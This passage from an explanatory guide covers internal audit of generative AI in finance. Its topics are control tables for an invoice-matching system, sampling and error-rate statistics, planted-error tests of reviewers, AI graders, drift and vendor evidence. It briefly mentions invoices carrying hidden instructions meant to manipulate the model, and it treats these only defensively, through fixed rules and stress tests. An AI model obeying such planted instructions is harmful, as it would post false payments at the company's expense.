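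| Wrong output: the system posts an invoice for goods that never came | Every posting agrees with an order and a delivery | Prevents: a fixed rule blocks postings that exceed the order's unpaid balance or lack a delivery record | Rule settings; list of blocked invoices | Share of test errors that the rule blocks |
| Wrong output that passes the rule | Wrong postings stay within the finance director's limit | Detects: the risk function repeats 200 posted matches a month from the original documents | Repeated matches and the documents | Wrong postings per 1,000, and their value |
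| Prompt change: new wording helps with one supplier and fails with another | Only tested and approved wording goes into use | Prevents: the software refuses to release a prompt without a test result and approval | Old and new wording; test; approval | Releases without approval |
| Model change: a vendor's update alters the matching | The company knows which version is running and how it performs | Detects: engineers rerun a fixed set of past invoices after each update, and weekly in case they missed one | Version log; test results | Change in errors since the last version |
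| Access: someone uses the system's account to alter a supplier's bank details | People and software can do only what their tasks require | Prevents: the system's account can post invoices but cannot pay them or edit suppliers | Access list; a failed attempt by the auditor | Accounts with excess access |
| Separation of duties: an engineer changes a setting to let a friend's invoices through | Nobody can both change a setting and approve the change | Prevents: the software rejects an approval by the person who made the change | List of roles; change records | People who hold both roles |
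| Confidence threshold: scores become less accurate, or staff lower the threshold | Invoices just above the threshold are accurate enough to post | Prevents: the system posts only above the approved threshold, and two people must approve a change | Threshold register; sample after each change | Errors among invoices scored 96 or 97 |
| Human review: clerks accept suggestions without looking | Clerks reach their own conclusions | Prevents: the clerk enters an order number before seeing the system's suggestion | Time stamps for both steps | How often clerk and system disagree |
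| Logging: nobody can reconstruct a posting | Staff can trace each posting to its invoice, prompt, model version and score | Detects: a daily count compares log entries with postings | Log; daily counts | Postings without a full entry |
| Privacy: the vendor receives a sole trader's personal details | The vendor receives only the personal data that matching needs | Prevents: a filter masks other personal data before the scan leaves the company | Sample of scans sent | Scans with unneeded personal data |
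| Unfair treatment: small or foreign suppliers wait longer for payment | Suppliers with valid invoices wait about equally long | Detects: a monthly comparison of errors and waiting times by supplier group | Comparison; action taken | Difference in days between groups |
| Rollback: a bad update keeps posting errors | Staff restore a good version and reverse wrong postings within a day | Corrects: engineers pause posting and restore the last good version; clerks recheck everything posted since the change | Records of rehearsals and real cases | Hours to restore; errors not yet reversed |

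The monthly recheck detects that the system has a problem, but it finds few of the individual errors. If 1% of the 3,800 automatic postings are wrong, that makes 38 errors, and a random sample of 200 postings would contain about two of them. To catch most of the 38, the finance director has to rely on other controls, such as the fixed rule. The fixed rule also limits the trick with hidden text, because a false instruction cannot create a delivery record.

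COSO suggests different measures for automated transactions, including how often staff reverse or override them. Deloitte also recommends tracking override percentages, along with the number and size of transactions, to detect drift. These figures are easy to collect but as ambiguous as the recruiters' overrides, so the table relies mainly on tests with a known answer or on repeated work.

COSO expects companies to replace a single pass-or-fail judgment with several tolerances, such as for accuracy, data leaks and bias. Having several tolerances suits a system that always makes some errors, but it also lets a manager excuse a breach of one limit by pointing to good results on the others. The accounts manager should decide in advance which breaches stop the system. A privacy breach might stop it at once, while slower payment to one group of suppliers would start an investigation.

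Thirteen controls are a lot for a small accounts department. The log, the access limits and the fixed rule are probably the ones to build first. Nobody can test the other controls properly without the log, and the access limits and the fixed rule reduce the damage when the model is wrong. Rollback is less dependable, because the vendor may have withdrawn the old model.

### How a legal team found a missing control

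In one of COSO's cases, a global legal team used generative AI to find "termination for convenience" clauses in supplier contracts, which let a party end a contract without giving a reason. A company that overlooks one may keep paying for something it could have cancelled.

The team's tests showed high accuracy on clean PDFs and a sharp drop on scanned faxes. An overall figure could have hidden the drop. If nine contracts in ten were clean PDFs and the rest were faxes, a tool that was right on 98% of the PDFs but only 60% of the faxes would still have an overall accuracy of about 94%.

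COSO traces the problem to the quality of the incoming documents, the competence of the reviewers and how others used the results. The team added a classifier to identify document types and set confidence thresholds that sent doubtful faxes to a person. Reviewers also had to confirm an extracted clause before anyone based a legal decision on it. Quarterly monitoring, which later detected the vendor's faulty update, was a further control, and the rollback was the corrective control.

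These changes seem sensible, but they may not close the whole gap. A reviewer who confirms extracted clauses can catch false finds but not clauses the tool missed, because she has nothing to confirm. The thresholds help only if the tool gives its omissions low scores. COSO does not mention a check on contracts in which the tool found no clause with high confidence, and reviewing a monthly sample of those would add little work. For the same reason, the manufacturer's risk function rechecks invoices that the system has already posted, as well as those it sent to the clerks.

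### What NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 add

Two older documents cover more kinds of AI. One is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for voluntary use by any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. Of its four functions, "govern" applies throughout the company, while "map", "measure" and "manage" can apply to a particular system at a particular stage.

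NIST considers harm to individuals, communities, society and the environment as well as the company's own objectives. Its characteristics of trustworthy AI include validity, safety, security, privacy and fairness. For the invoice system, this broader scope matters most in the row on unfair treatment. COSO names bias as a general risk, but its profile for automated transactions contains no control for it. An auditor who used only that profile could miss that small suppliers wait longer to be paid.

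The framework omits most of what a finance auditor would look for next. It has no test of reliance on AI in financial reporting, and it sets out results to achieve but not who must approve a threshold change or what record to keep.

NIST is revising version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework. In July 2025, the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. It is unclear how this will affect the passages on fairness, so a company that uses the framework as an audit criterion should record which version it used.

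According to KPMG (2026), NIST has also released a preliminary draft of a profile that extends its cybersecurity framework to AI, for use with the AI framework. In June 2026, NIST (2026) reported a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI security. The proof is consistent with COSO's preference for continuous monitoring, though it concerns attacks rather than ordinary errors such as a misread invoice.

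ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and routines a company uses to direct its AI work. It is for organisations of any size that provide or use AI (ISO/IEC, 2023). The first edition, from December 2023, is still current, and Slovenia's adopted version, SIST's *Information technology* (2026), is based on the same text.

The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10, which The Art of Service's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* summarises. A company must set criteria for AI risk, assess and treat the risks, and assess the impact of its AI systems. It must also write a statement of applicability, which records the controls it has chosen and its reasons for leaving others out. An annex lists 38 reference controls, grouped under nine control objectives, that Mohandas says organisations may implement. The clause on evaluation also requires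 internal audits of the management system, which neither COSO's guidance nor NIST's framework requires.

The impact assessment could identify the small suppliers before launch, when a remedy costs little. The statement of applicability also helps an auditor, who can challenge a written reason for omitting a control more easily than an unexplained omission. But a company can run an orderly management system and still use an invoice tool that makes too many mistakes, because the standard lets the company set its own limits. For the same reason, a vendor's certificate under the standard doesn't show that its tool is accurate enough.

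The manufacturer could reasonably take its detailed controls from COSO, use NIST's list of characteristics to check for harms those controls miss, and take the impact assessment and the statement of applicability from ISO/IEC 42001. Adopting all three in full would mostly produce duplicate paperwork. A US bank would also compare its controls with the examiner framework that the OCC issued in November. That framework has a separate pillar for resilience, which includes how critical work continues while an AI system is down.

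### How much authority the guidance has

Accounting and consulting firms disagree about the status of COSO's paper. Uniqus' *Internal Controls Over Generative AI* (2026) calls the paper an "authoritative framework", and EY describes it as "requiring real-time evidence of how AI shapes judgments". Deloitte advises companies not to treat it as a prescriptive rulebook. KPMG says that it is neither a formally issued framework nor an update of the 2013 framework, and that its risks and controls are not a complete set.

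KPMG is right about the paper's formal status. COSO issues frameworks through a formal process, and this paper is guidance on applying an existing one. COSO partly caused the confusion by advertising "minimum control expectations" at the front of the paper but describing the examples in the appendix as illustrative. An auditor can adopt one of the paper's controls as a criterion if she and the accounts manager agree that it suits the risk, but she should not report a missing control as a breach of COSO's requirements.

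The paper may still influence practice, whatever its formal status. EisnerAmper, another accounting firm, expects external auditors to refer to it more often when they evaluate controls over AI. If a company's external auditor uses COSO's definition of reliance, the finance director will have to use it in answering the auditor.

The lack of evidence is a more serious limit than the lack of authority. COSO names no company in its cases and gives no error rates from before or after the changes. It says the legal team's accuracy "dropped sharply" on faxes, but not by how much or how far it recovered. The paper contains no measurements showing whether its controls reduce errors or which ones are worth their cost. Its recommendations rest on professional judgement and long experience with other kinds of system, which is a reasonable basis for choosing controls to try but a weak one for telling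 a board that they work.

The manufacturer can produce some of the missing evidence itself by testing the fixed rule on past postings before introducing it. Suppose a year of monthly rechecks covers 2,400 automatic postings and finds 24 wrong ones. Engineers can apply the rule to the same 2,400. If it would have blocked 18 of the 24 errors and held up 48 correct invoices, then across the year's 45,600 automatic postings it would prevent about 342 errors and delay about 912 correct invoices. Clerks would have to look at all 1,254, which would take roughly 63 hours at three minutes each.

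These figures are rough because they depend on only 24 errors, but the finance director can compare them with the cost of wrong payments. The same method works for thresholds and other automatic checks, but not for training or named ownership, because nobody can rerun last year's invoices with a better-trained clerk or a more attentive manager.

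## Testing a system whose outputs vary

Rerunning last year's invoices shows what a fixed rule would have blocked, but not how often the whole system posts an invoice wrongly. An auditor has to estimate that rate from a sample and judge how long the estimate will hold.

### Why one test can be enough for fixed software

The PCAOB lets external auditors test an entirely automated control once and rely on the result in later years, because such a control does not break down through human failure. It calls this strategy benchmarking. Auditors must still confirm that the company's controls over program changes and access are working, and that nobody has altered the control since the original test. They also repeat the test from time to time, because the business can change even if the program does not. In the PCAOB's example, a control designed on the assumption that a file contains only positive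 amounts stops working once staff start posting credits.

At the manufacturer, this approach suits the fixed rule that blocks postings without a delivery record, but not the model that reads the invoices, because one correct match is weak evidence that the next will be correct. The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software that the customer cannot modify, but COSO warns that a hosted AI model can still change, sometimes without visible notice.

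A year without complaints does not show that a control works. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor has to test the control directly and cannot infer that it works because she found no misstatements. She can save time by benchmarking the fixed rule and use that time to sample the model's output.

### Defining an error and a tolerable rate

The measured error rate depends heavily on what the auditor counts as an error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, which draft doctors' notes from recorded consultations. Their search of 565 notes produced 13,678 candidate errors. Of these, 5,898 were important enough to pursue, and 618 remained after two AI models tried to refute each one. The share of notes with an error is one in three, as the title says, but it falls to 24.8% without invented identities and dates, which a patient record would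 have supplied. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors, compared with 54% to 86% in other published audits. Fox and colleagues think differences in method alone could explain the gap.

For the invoice system, an error could be any automatic posting with the wrong supplier, order or amount. An invoice sent to a clerk unnecessarily wastes three minutes but isn't a wrong posting, so the auditor counts it separately. She and the accounts manager should agree on the definition before anyone sees the results, because afterwards each will have a reason to argue about borderline cases.

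The finance director decides the tolerable error rate, and a break-even calculation can help. If it takes 3 minutes to check a posting and 150 minutes to correct a wrong one, checking every posting saves time when more than 2% (3/150) are wrong. Lijo (2026) derives a similar threshold in *Counting the Bandages* for a worker who can choose how long to search for a mistake. The calculation here assumes that checking catches every error. It also ignores the size of each mistake, so the auditor should check the largest postings separately, whatever the error rate.

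### Drawing the sample and establishing correct answers

A simple random sample contains few of the difficult cases. Suppose 10% of the 3,800 automatic postings each month come from poor scans or unfamiliar layouts. A sample of 300 would include only about 30 difficult invoices. The auditor could instead draw 150 easy invoices and 150 difficult ones, at random within each group.

If she finds no errors among the easy invoices and 12 among the difficult ones, the difficult group has an error rate of 8%. The estimate for the whole system is 90% × 0% + 10% × 8%, or 0.8%. Dividing 12 by 300 would give 4%, which is five times too high, because difficult invoices make up half the sample but only a tenth of the work. The split makes the estimate for the easy invoices less precise, but it shows where the errors are.

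COSO also recommends stress tests with unusual cases. The auditor might try an invoice with two currencies or hidden instructions. These tests show what can go wrong, but she should leave them out of the estimated error rate because she didn't choose them at random.

Next she needs the right answers. Two people match each sampled invoice using the original documents, without seeing the system's answer, and a third settles disagreements. This takes time, but mistakes in their answers would distort the test. If they are wrong on 1% of 300 invoices, even a perfect system will appear to make about three errors. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), an experiment on AI that classifies documents for public services, counted an answer as correct if it matched human coders' labels, and acknowledges that those labels may be wrong.

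Rechecking every disagreement between the answer key and the system removes most of these false errors. It misses cases where the people and the system made the same mistake, so the auditor should also recheck some of the agreements.

### Running the system and estimating the rate

The test has to use the same model version, prompt, settings and data connections as the live system. For invoices already posted, the auditor can use the logged output. For a system that is not yet live, she has to run the sample herself, ideally several times. An error on the same invoice in all five of five runs points to a lasting weakness, such as a layout the model misreads. If the error appears in only one of the five, the company might catch such errors by running each invoice twice and sending it to a clerk if the results differ.

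Repeated runs don't enlarge the sample. Five runs of the same 60 invoices produce 300 results, but they test only the layouts found in those 60 invoices.

Suppose the auditor tests 60 invoices and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 4.9%, each invoice would have a 95.1% chance of being right, and the chance of getting all 60 right would be 0.951 multiplied by itself 60 times, or about 5%. Any higher rate would make a clean sample even less likely. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 4.9%. For a clean sample of *n* items, the formula is:

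highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Dividing 3 by the number of items, *n*, gives nearly the same answer. If she does find errors, she looks for the error rate at which she would find that many or fewer only 5% of the time. The spreadsheet formula is BETA.INV(0.95, k+1, n−k), where *k* is the number of errors.

| Errors found | Items tested | Rate in the sample | True rate could be as high as |
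|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 0 | 300 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 300 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 150 | 1.3% | 4.1% |
| 6 | 600 | 1.0% | 2.0% |

These limits are for simple random samples. A sample split by difficulty needs a calculation that weights the groups.

Two errors in 150 invoices is a rate below 2%, but the sample is too small to show whether the system meets the 2% limit. The true error rate could be as low as 0.2% or as high as 4%. If it is about 1%, the auditor needs to check roughly 600 invoices to show that it is below 2%, which takes one person 30 hours at three minutes each.

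The auditor should fix the sample size in advance. If she keeps adding invoices until the figure falls below the limit, she will pass a bad system more than 5% of the time. Her conclusion should name the period, the model version and the prompt, because it applies only to those.

### Testing human reviewers with planted errors

The auditor can test the clerks who check low-scoring invoices by planting errors, much as she would test the recruiters. She takes 50 invoices whose correct orders are known, attaches a plausible wrong order to each, and adds them to the clerks' queue.

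Suppose the clerks catch 35 of the 50 planted errors, or 70%. They review 1,200 invoices a month, so they get through 10,000 in a little over eight months. If the system's suggestion is wrong on 4% of those, the clerks will catch about 280 of the 400 errors and miss about 120. But 50 planted errors give only a rough estimate. At 95% confidence, the true catch rate could be as low as about 58%, in which case the clerks would miss nearly 170 errors.

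The auditor should also count how many correct matches the clerks reject, since a clerk who rejects everything would score 50 out of 50. She should spread the planted errors over several weeks, because a sudden run of bad invoices would make the clerks more alert than usual. She needs a list of the planted invoices so that before the payment run she can remove any that the clerks approved.

Planted errors can be too easy to catch. Lijo tested an AI reviewer on financial briefs with planted wrong figures. It caught 89% of figures taken from another company, which appeared twice in the brief, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds. Missing information may be the hardest to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. All seven errors that no reviewer caught were omissions. These results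 come from AI reviewers, but an auditor testing human reviewers should also plant errors that copy the system's real mistakes and include some omissions, such as an invoice line with no matching order.

### What experiments show about people checking AI

How a company describes an AI system can affect how carefully people check it. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,200 managers. According to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, the managers worked in HR or finance and had 20 minutes to review five documents with built-in errors. The documents were identical, but one group was told they came from an AI tool, another from an "AI employee" named ALEX-3, and a third from a person.

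When the AI was called an "employee", managers found 18% fewer errors. They also assigned 9 percentage points less of the accountability to individuals and 8 points more to the AI. The effect may be limited to managers whose companies already put AI agents on their organisation charts, so companies can't assume an 18% drop everywhere. Still, calling an invoice system a tool is an easy precaution.

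The effort of correcting an error seems to matter as well. In *Bias in the Loop*, participants checked an AI's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Those who had to type the right value whenever they flagged an error made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, and attitude predicted performance better than any demographic factor. A bonus payment made no meaningful difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the number of participants at 2,784, which makes this one of the stronger results. At the manufacturer, a clerk who can accept a match with one click but must fill in a form to reject it has a reason to accept it.

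The evidence that warnings help is weaker. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who received a warning later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who did not. These later reports don't show whether participants corrected the errors at the time, and the two groups' estimates of the AI's error rate did not differ significantly.

In an experiment, Lijo told an AI reviewer that 3% of the drafts contained errors, when the true rate was 30%. On average it checked about seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. When he told it the true rate, none did. Telling it to treat the 3% claim as unverified hardly helped. The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a figure that exposed it, so all the failures came from not looking up those figures. If clerks behave the same way,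 the auditor could learn a lot by checking whether they opened the purchase order.

None of these experiments involved invoice clerks, so the company has to measure its own catch rate. It can also test remedies. Besides the blind first judgement that the manufacturer already uses, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring reviewers to give a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, and auditing a sample of agreements. The auditor could plant 50 errors under the old arrangement and 50 under a new one, then compare the catch rates.

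### Using one model to grade another

Checking 600 invoices by hand takes 30 hours. A second AI model could grade all 3,800 postings instead. The grader makes mistakes too, but the auditor can correct for them if she knows how often they happen.

Suppose the grader flags 8% of the postings as wrong. On invoices with known answers, it catches 80% of the errors and passes 97% of the correct items, so it wrongly flags the other 3%. If the true error rate is *r*, the flags come from both wrong and correct postings:

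8% = 80% × r + 3% × (1 − r)

8% = 3% + 77% × r

r = 5 ÷ 77 = 6.5%

The true rate is therefore about 6.5%, not 8%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it and adds a way to calculate the corrected rate's margin of error.

That margin can be wide. If the auditor measured the grader on 100 wrong and 100 correct invoices, the true rate under Lee and colleagues' formula could be anywhere from under 1% to about 10%, even with 5,000 graded postings. Most of this uncertainty comes from the correct invoices. If the grader wrongly flagged 5% of them instead of 3%, false alarms would account for more than half of all flags. Lee and colleagues advise putting more hand checks where they reduce the uncertainty most. With 900 correct and 100 wrong invoices, the range narrows to 4.7% to 8.3%.

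But that takes 1,000 hand checks, and hand-checking a random sample of 1,000 postings would give a range of about 5% to 8% without a grader. The grader does worse when errors are rarer. At a true error rate of 1%, Lee and colleagues' formula implies that an auditor using the grader would need about five times as many hand checks to match the precision of hand checking alone. On one set of chatbot comparisons, they found that human-only checking was more precise than using any of the graders they tested, though a grader did better on an easier set. For an invoice system with few errors, a grader is therefore more useful for finding individual mistakes than for estimating how many there are.

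### How reliable AI graders are

Companies often justify using a grader by how often it agrees with people, but a high agreement rate can be misleading. If 95% of postings are correct, a grader that passes every posting agrees with a perfect human checker 95% of the time, even though it misses every error.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 AI graders from nine providers, including some of the best models as of April 2026, and collected about 541,000 judgements. They compared raw agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. On one widely used set of chatbot answers, every grader's raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than its kappa. Raw agreement of 85% on that set corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement.

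Those graders had to match people's preferences, which are partly a matter of taste. On questions with objectively correct answers, the best grader reached a kappa of 0.875 and the weakest reached 0.27. Graders changed rank by up to 14 places between sets of questions, so a good score on a public test is weak evidence of how well a grader will judge invoices. Two graders gave very stable verdicts but tended to favour whichever answer came first, so an auditor who checked only for consistency would have passed both.

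Other graders change their verdicts when they repeat the same comparison. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two models to compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the one the model gave most often for that pair. A majority vote needed 11 repeats to have a 95% probability of matching the majority verdict from all 50. The study covered only 29 tasks and two older models from one provider, and the test was hard because Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning also reversed a quarter of the majority verdicts tested.

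The correction can fail even with a stable grader if the auditor reuses the grader's error rates on a different model. Suppose the vendor's update raises the invoice system's true error rate from 6.5% to 8%, but the mistakes are now subtler and the grader catches only half of all of them. It now flags about 6.8% of postings. The auditor applies the old catch rate of 80% and estimates an error rate of 4.9%, so the system appears to have improved when it has become worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a real reversal of this kind between two models answering biology questions, where the correction showed with high confidence that the more accurate model was less accurate. The auditor therefore has to measure the grader's error rates again whenever the graded system changes, which removes much of the saving.

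Several graders together can catch more errors than one, because they miss different errors. In Litvak's test, the best system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors and the worst caught 30, but the systems together caught 93. Combining their flags also combines their false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. A grader's name or purpose is a poor guide to its performance. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the stronger systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors planted in scientific papers, while two specialised models caught less than 3% of errors overall.

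### Drift, updates and repeated tests

A vendor's update makes earlier test results out of date, because they describe a model the company no longer uses. To see what changed, engineers can run the same 500 invoices through the old and new versions. Suppose nine answers go from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this bad would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, so the new version is probably worse.

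Some answers would change even between two runs of the same version, so engineers should run the old version twice and count how many do. They also need to know which version they tested, but many vendors offer a general model name that always points to the latest one. *Beyond accuracy* repeated its runs under such a name about five months later and could not separate the effect of different settings from the effect of time.

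A fixed set of old invoices cannot reveal drift caused by new supplier layouts. To detect it, the company needs fresh samples, such as the 200 postings the risk function rechecks each month. At an error rate of 1%, an alarm set at five errors would go off by chance in about one month in twenty. If the rate rose to 3%, the alarm would go off in about seven months out of ten, so a serious decline could easily go unnoticed for a month or two. COSO suggests also watching for shifts in the confidence scores, which takes little work because nobody has to work out the correct answers.

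Over a year, those rechecks found 24 errors in 2,400 postings, which puts the true rate at no more than about 1.4%. But that calculation assumes the same system ran all year. If the vendor updated the model in May and September, the average could hide four months with a higher error rate. The auditor can sample each version separately, which at 300 invoices each means checking 900 invoices over 45 hours. Alternatively, she could test whether the company's own controls work after each update and take only a small sample herself. This second approach takes less time and suits a system that changes every few weeks, provided the company actually tests each update. In one of COSO's examples, a retrained expense-monitoring model goes live only after people have compared it with the old version and both the control owner and the reviewers have signed off.

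### The logs an auditor needs

An auditor can usually rerun a fixed program to find out what it did in April. A generative model may give a different answer the second time, so the log may be the only evidence of what it produced. Besides the prompt, output and model version, COSO suggests keeping system messages, parameters and plugins. For each invoice, the manufacturer's log would need:

| Record | What the auditor can check |
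|---|---|
| The scan and order data exactly as the model received them | Whether the fault was in the data or the model |
| The full prompt, including standing instructions | Whether staff used the approved wording |
| Model version and settings | Which test results apply |
| The output and confidence score | What the system produced at the time |
| The result of each fixed rule | Whether a rule blocked the posting, or should have |
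| When the clerk opened the order and what she decided | Whether she checked the match herself |
| Any later correction, with the reason | Which errors people found, and how late |

The auditor can use a log as evidence only if she can trust it. She can submit a few invoices and check whether the entries match what she sent. She should also find out who can edit or delete entries, because an engineer who can change both the threshold and the log could hide a change to the threshold. External auditors face stricter expectations. An SEC notice describes PCAOB amendments that emphasise IT controls and specify how auditors should evaluate the reliability of external information the company gives them. The amendments apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

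Full logs also hold personal data and trade secrets, so the company should limit who can read them.

### Testing for unequal treatment

A good overall result can hide poor results for a small group. Suppose the auditor tests 300 invoice postings and finds no errors, but only 15 of the invoices came from foreign suppliers. Finding no errors in those 15 is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 18% for foreign suppliers. To draw a conclusion about that group, she has to sample enough of its invoices.

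The system that ranks job applicants needs a different test, because no record comparable to a purchase order shows who was suitable. The auditor can copy 200 real applications, change only the name and other signs of the applicant's sex, and submit both versions. She also submits the unchanged applications a second time to see how much the ranking varies when nothing has changed. Suppose 6 of them move into or out of the top 120 between runs. If the two versions of an application fall on different sides of that cutoff in 25 cases, and the woman's version ranks lower in 20 of them, chance is an unlikely explanation.

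This test cannot detect indirect discrimination. The system might mark down career breaks, which more women take, and changing the applicant's name would not reveal this. To detect it, the auditor has to compare how the system treats suitable men and suitable women. The recruiters' blind judgements help to identify suitable applicants, but they cover only 30 random applications a month, or 360 a year. If 10% of these are suitable, the auditor has only 36 people to compare, which is enough to detect only a large difference. The company may also not know every applicant's sex or ethnic origin, and data protection law restricts how it can find out.

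The auditor and the head of recruitment need to agree in advance on what equal treatment means. The system might identify suitable men and suitable women at the same rate and still put more men in the top 120 if more suitable men applied.

### Concluding without an explanation

Auditors can measure a large language model's error rate without understanding how it reaches its answers. This matters because nobody can yet fully explain why a model matched an invoice to a particular order, and some auditors will feel that they cannot sign a conclusion about something they do not understand. If people can establish the right match from the order and delivery record, auditors can check a sample to see how often the model gets it right.

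*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations made people rely more on wrong answers, but reduced that reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. So an auditor should ask the system to cite evidence more than reasons. A clerk can open the order line and delivery note behind each match in seconds if the system names them, but she has no quick way to check a paragraph about why the match is plausible.

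The strongest reason to want an explanation of the model is that results from a sample apply only to cases like those in it. If the auditor knew how the model recognised a supplier, she could predict what it would do with a new layout or a forged invoice. Without that knowledge, she cannot extend her conclusion to a country the system has never handled, or to a fraudster who studies its weaknesses. The design is also harder to judge, because she can assess the thresholds, rules and reviews around the model but not whether the model's own method is sound.

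Testing outputs is also less useful where people disagree about the right answer, such as whether a job applicant is suitable. An applicant who asks why the system ranked her 900th needs an answer about her own case, which an average error rate does not provide.

Sampling can't give enough assurance about rare but very costly errors, even when the right answer is clear. To show that fewer than 1 posting in 10,000 is wrong, the auditor would have to check about 30,000 and find no errors, and that is nearly eight months of automatic postings. If one wrong payment could ruin the company, she has to rely on a limit the model cannot override, such as a fixed cap on what it may post without human approval, which she can test in an afternoon.

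## AI bought from vendors or built into other software

The manufacturer owns the cap on automatic postings and can test it at any time, but another company owns the model. Several companies may stand between the manufacturer and the model's developer. For example, an accounting software vendor might rent the model from a cloud company, which gets it from the developer.

### What the customer can see

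The manufacturer can log everything it sends to the model and everything that comes back, but it cannot see the vendor's internal logs. It normally gets only a general description of the training data and the test results the vendor chose to publish. EU data protection law makes vendors tell customers which subcontractors handle personal data for them, but the list need not name the model or its version.

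A vendor's announced update dates may not cover every change, because a provider can change how it runs a model while keeping the same name. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that providers may quietly serve compressed or altered versions, which customers struggle to detect because they have no access to the model itself.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for such changes at 189 endpoints, the addresses at which software calls a hosted model. Every hour they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probability the model gave to each possible first word of its answer. In just over four months they found 37 suspected changes, or a little under one per endpoint per year. None were at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 involved models anyone can download and host.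 When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not give details.

### The customer stays responsible

Since 15 September 2026, the IIA's *Third-Party Topical Requirement* (2025) has been binding on internal auditors who give assurance on vendors. It applies even if the vendor only comes up during another audit, for example when the auditor follows an invoice from order to payment, and it also covers the vendor's subcontractors. The text doesn't mention AI, but the IIA states that a company remains accountable for the risks when it hires someone else to help meet its objectives.

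The auditor must assess how the company chooses, contracts with, monitors and leaves its vendors, which she can do without visiting them. She must check, for instance, that the company has a complete list of its vendors, verifies the information they provide, and has a plan for replacing them and recovering its data.

Companies are required to re-evaluate a vendor's performance "periodically and whenever the agreement changes", but an AI model can change while the agreement stays the same. The manufacturer therefore needs to add its own trigger for re-evaluation, such as any change that could affect outputs.

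A company that acts on a vendor's AI output without checking it can face a lawsuit. In Kentucky, a former electrician at a Ford truck plant sued Ford and the catering company Aramark for defamation, according to Bureau of AI's *Ford and Aramark sued by ex-worker*. He alleges that Aramark's AI surveillance at a self-checkout flagged his $1.95 cookie as stolen although his debit card had been charged, and that Ford fired him without looking at the payment records. Ford reversed the dismissal after Aramark acknowledged that his card had been charged. The electrician is seeking more than $75,000 plus punitive damages.

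If his account is right, Ford lacked a control requiring anyone who receives a theft alert to compare it with the payment record before acting on it. The comparison would have taken minutes, and only Ford could require it before dismissing anyone. Companies also answer to outsiders for the AI they use. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay when chatbots invent answers that sound like policy.

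### What vendor evidence proves

A customer can draw on seven main kinds of evidence, most of which concern the vendor rather than the customer's use of the system.

| Evidence | What it covers | Period | Who pays | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Promises on data, service, notice and liability | The contract's term, unless the vendor may amend it | Each side pays its own lawyers | Whether the vendor keeps the promises |
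| Right to audit | Whatever the clause lets auditors see at the vendor | The visit and the records they inspect | Usually the customer | How the model handles this customer's invoices |
| Notice of changes | New versions and retirement dates | Weeks or months ahead | The vendor; the customer pays for new tests | Changes the vendor does not announce |
| SOC 2 report | The vendor's controls over security and any other chosen topics | One date, or a past period | The vendor | Whether outputs are right; anything since the period ended |
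| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the vendor manages its AI work | Normally three years, with yearly checks | The vendor | Whether a given model is accurate |
| System documentation | The vendor's own tests and stated limits | One version, at release | The vendor | Results with the customer's prompt and data |
| Customer's own tests | The system as the customer uses it | Until the model, prompt or data change | The customer | Security and anything else inside the vendor |

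Contract terms protect a customer better than a vendor's published policy, which the vendor can rewrite. In August 2025, Anthropic promised on its *Model Deprecations* page to give at least six months' notice before retiring a public model, but it now promises at least 60 days. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, but on 14 October 2026 it gave users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months' notice. Its policy allows faster shutdowns for safety or compliance, but its list of retirements gives no reason for this one. A customer on OpenAI's community forum complained of a shutdown "without required notice".

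A notice clause should also cover changes to the hardware and software that run a model, not only new versions of it. Microsoft states that the weights of a generally available model, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are fixed. Yet Chauvin and colleagues found two suspected changes across four endpoints on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Their test cannot identify the cause, but it could be new hardware or software, which a vendor would not have to announce under a clause that covers only "new versions".

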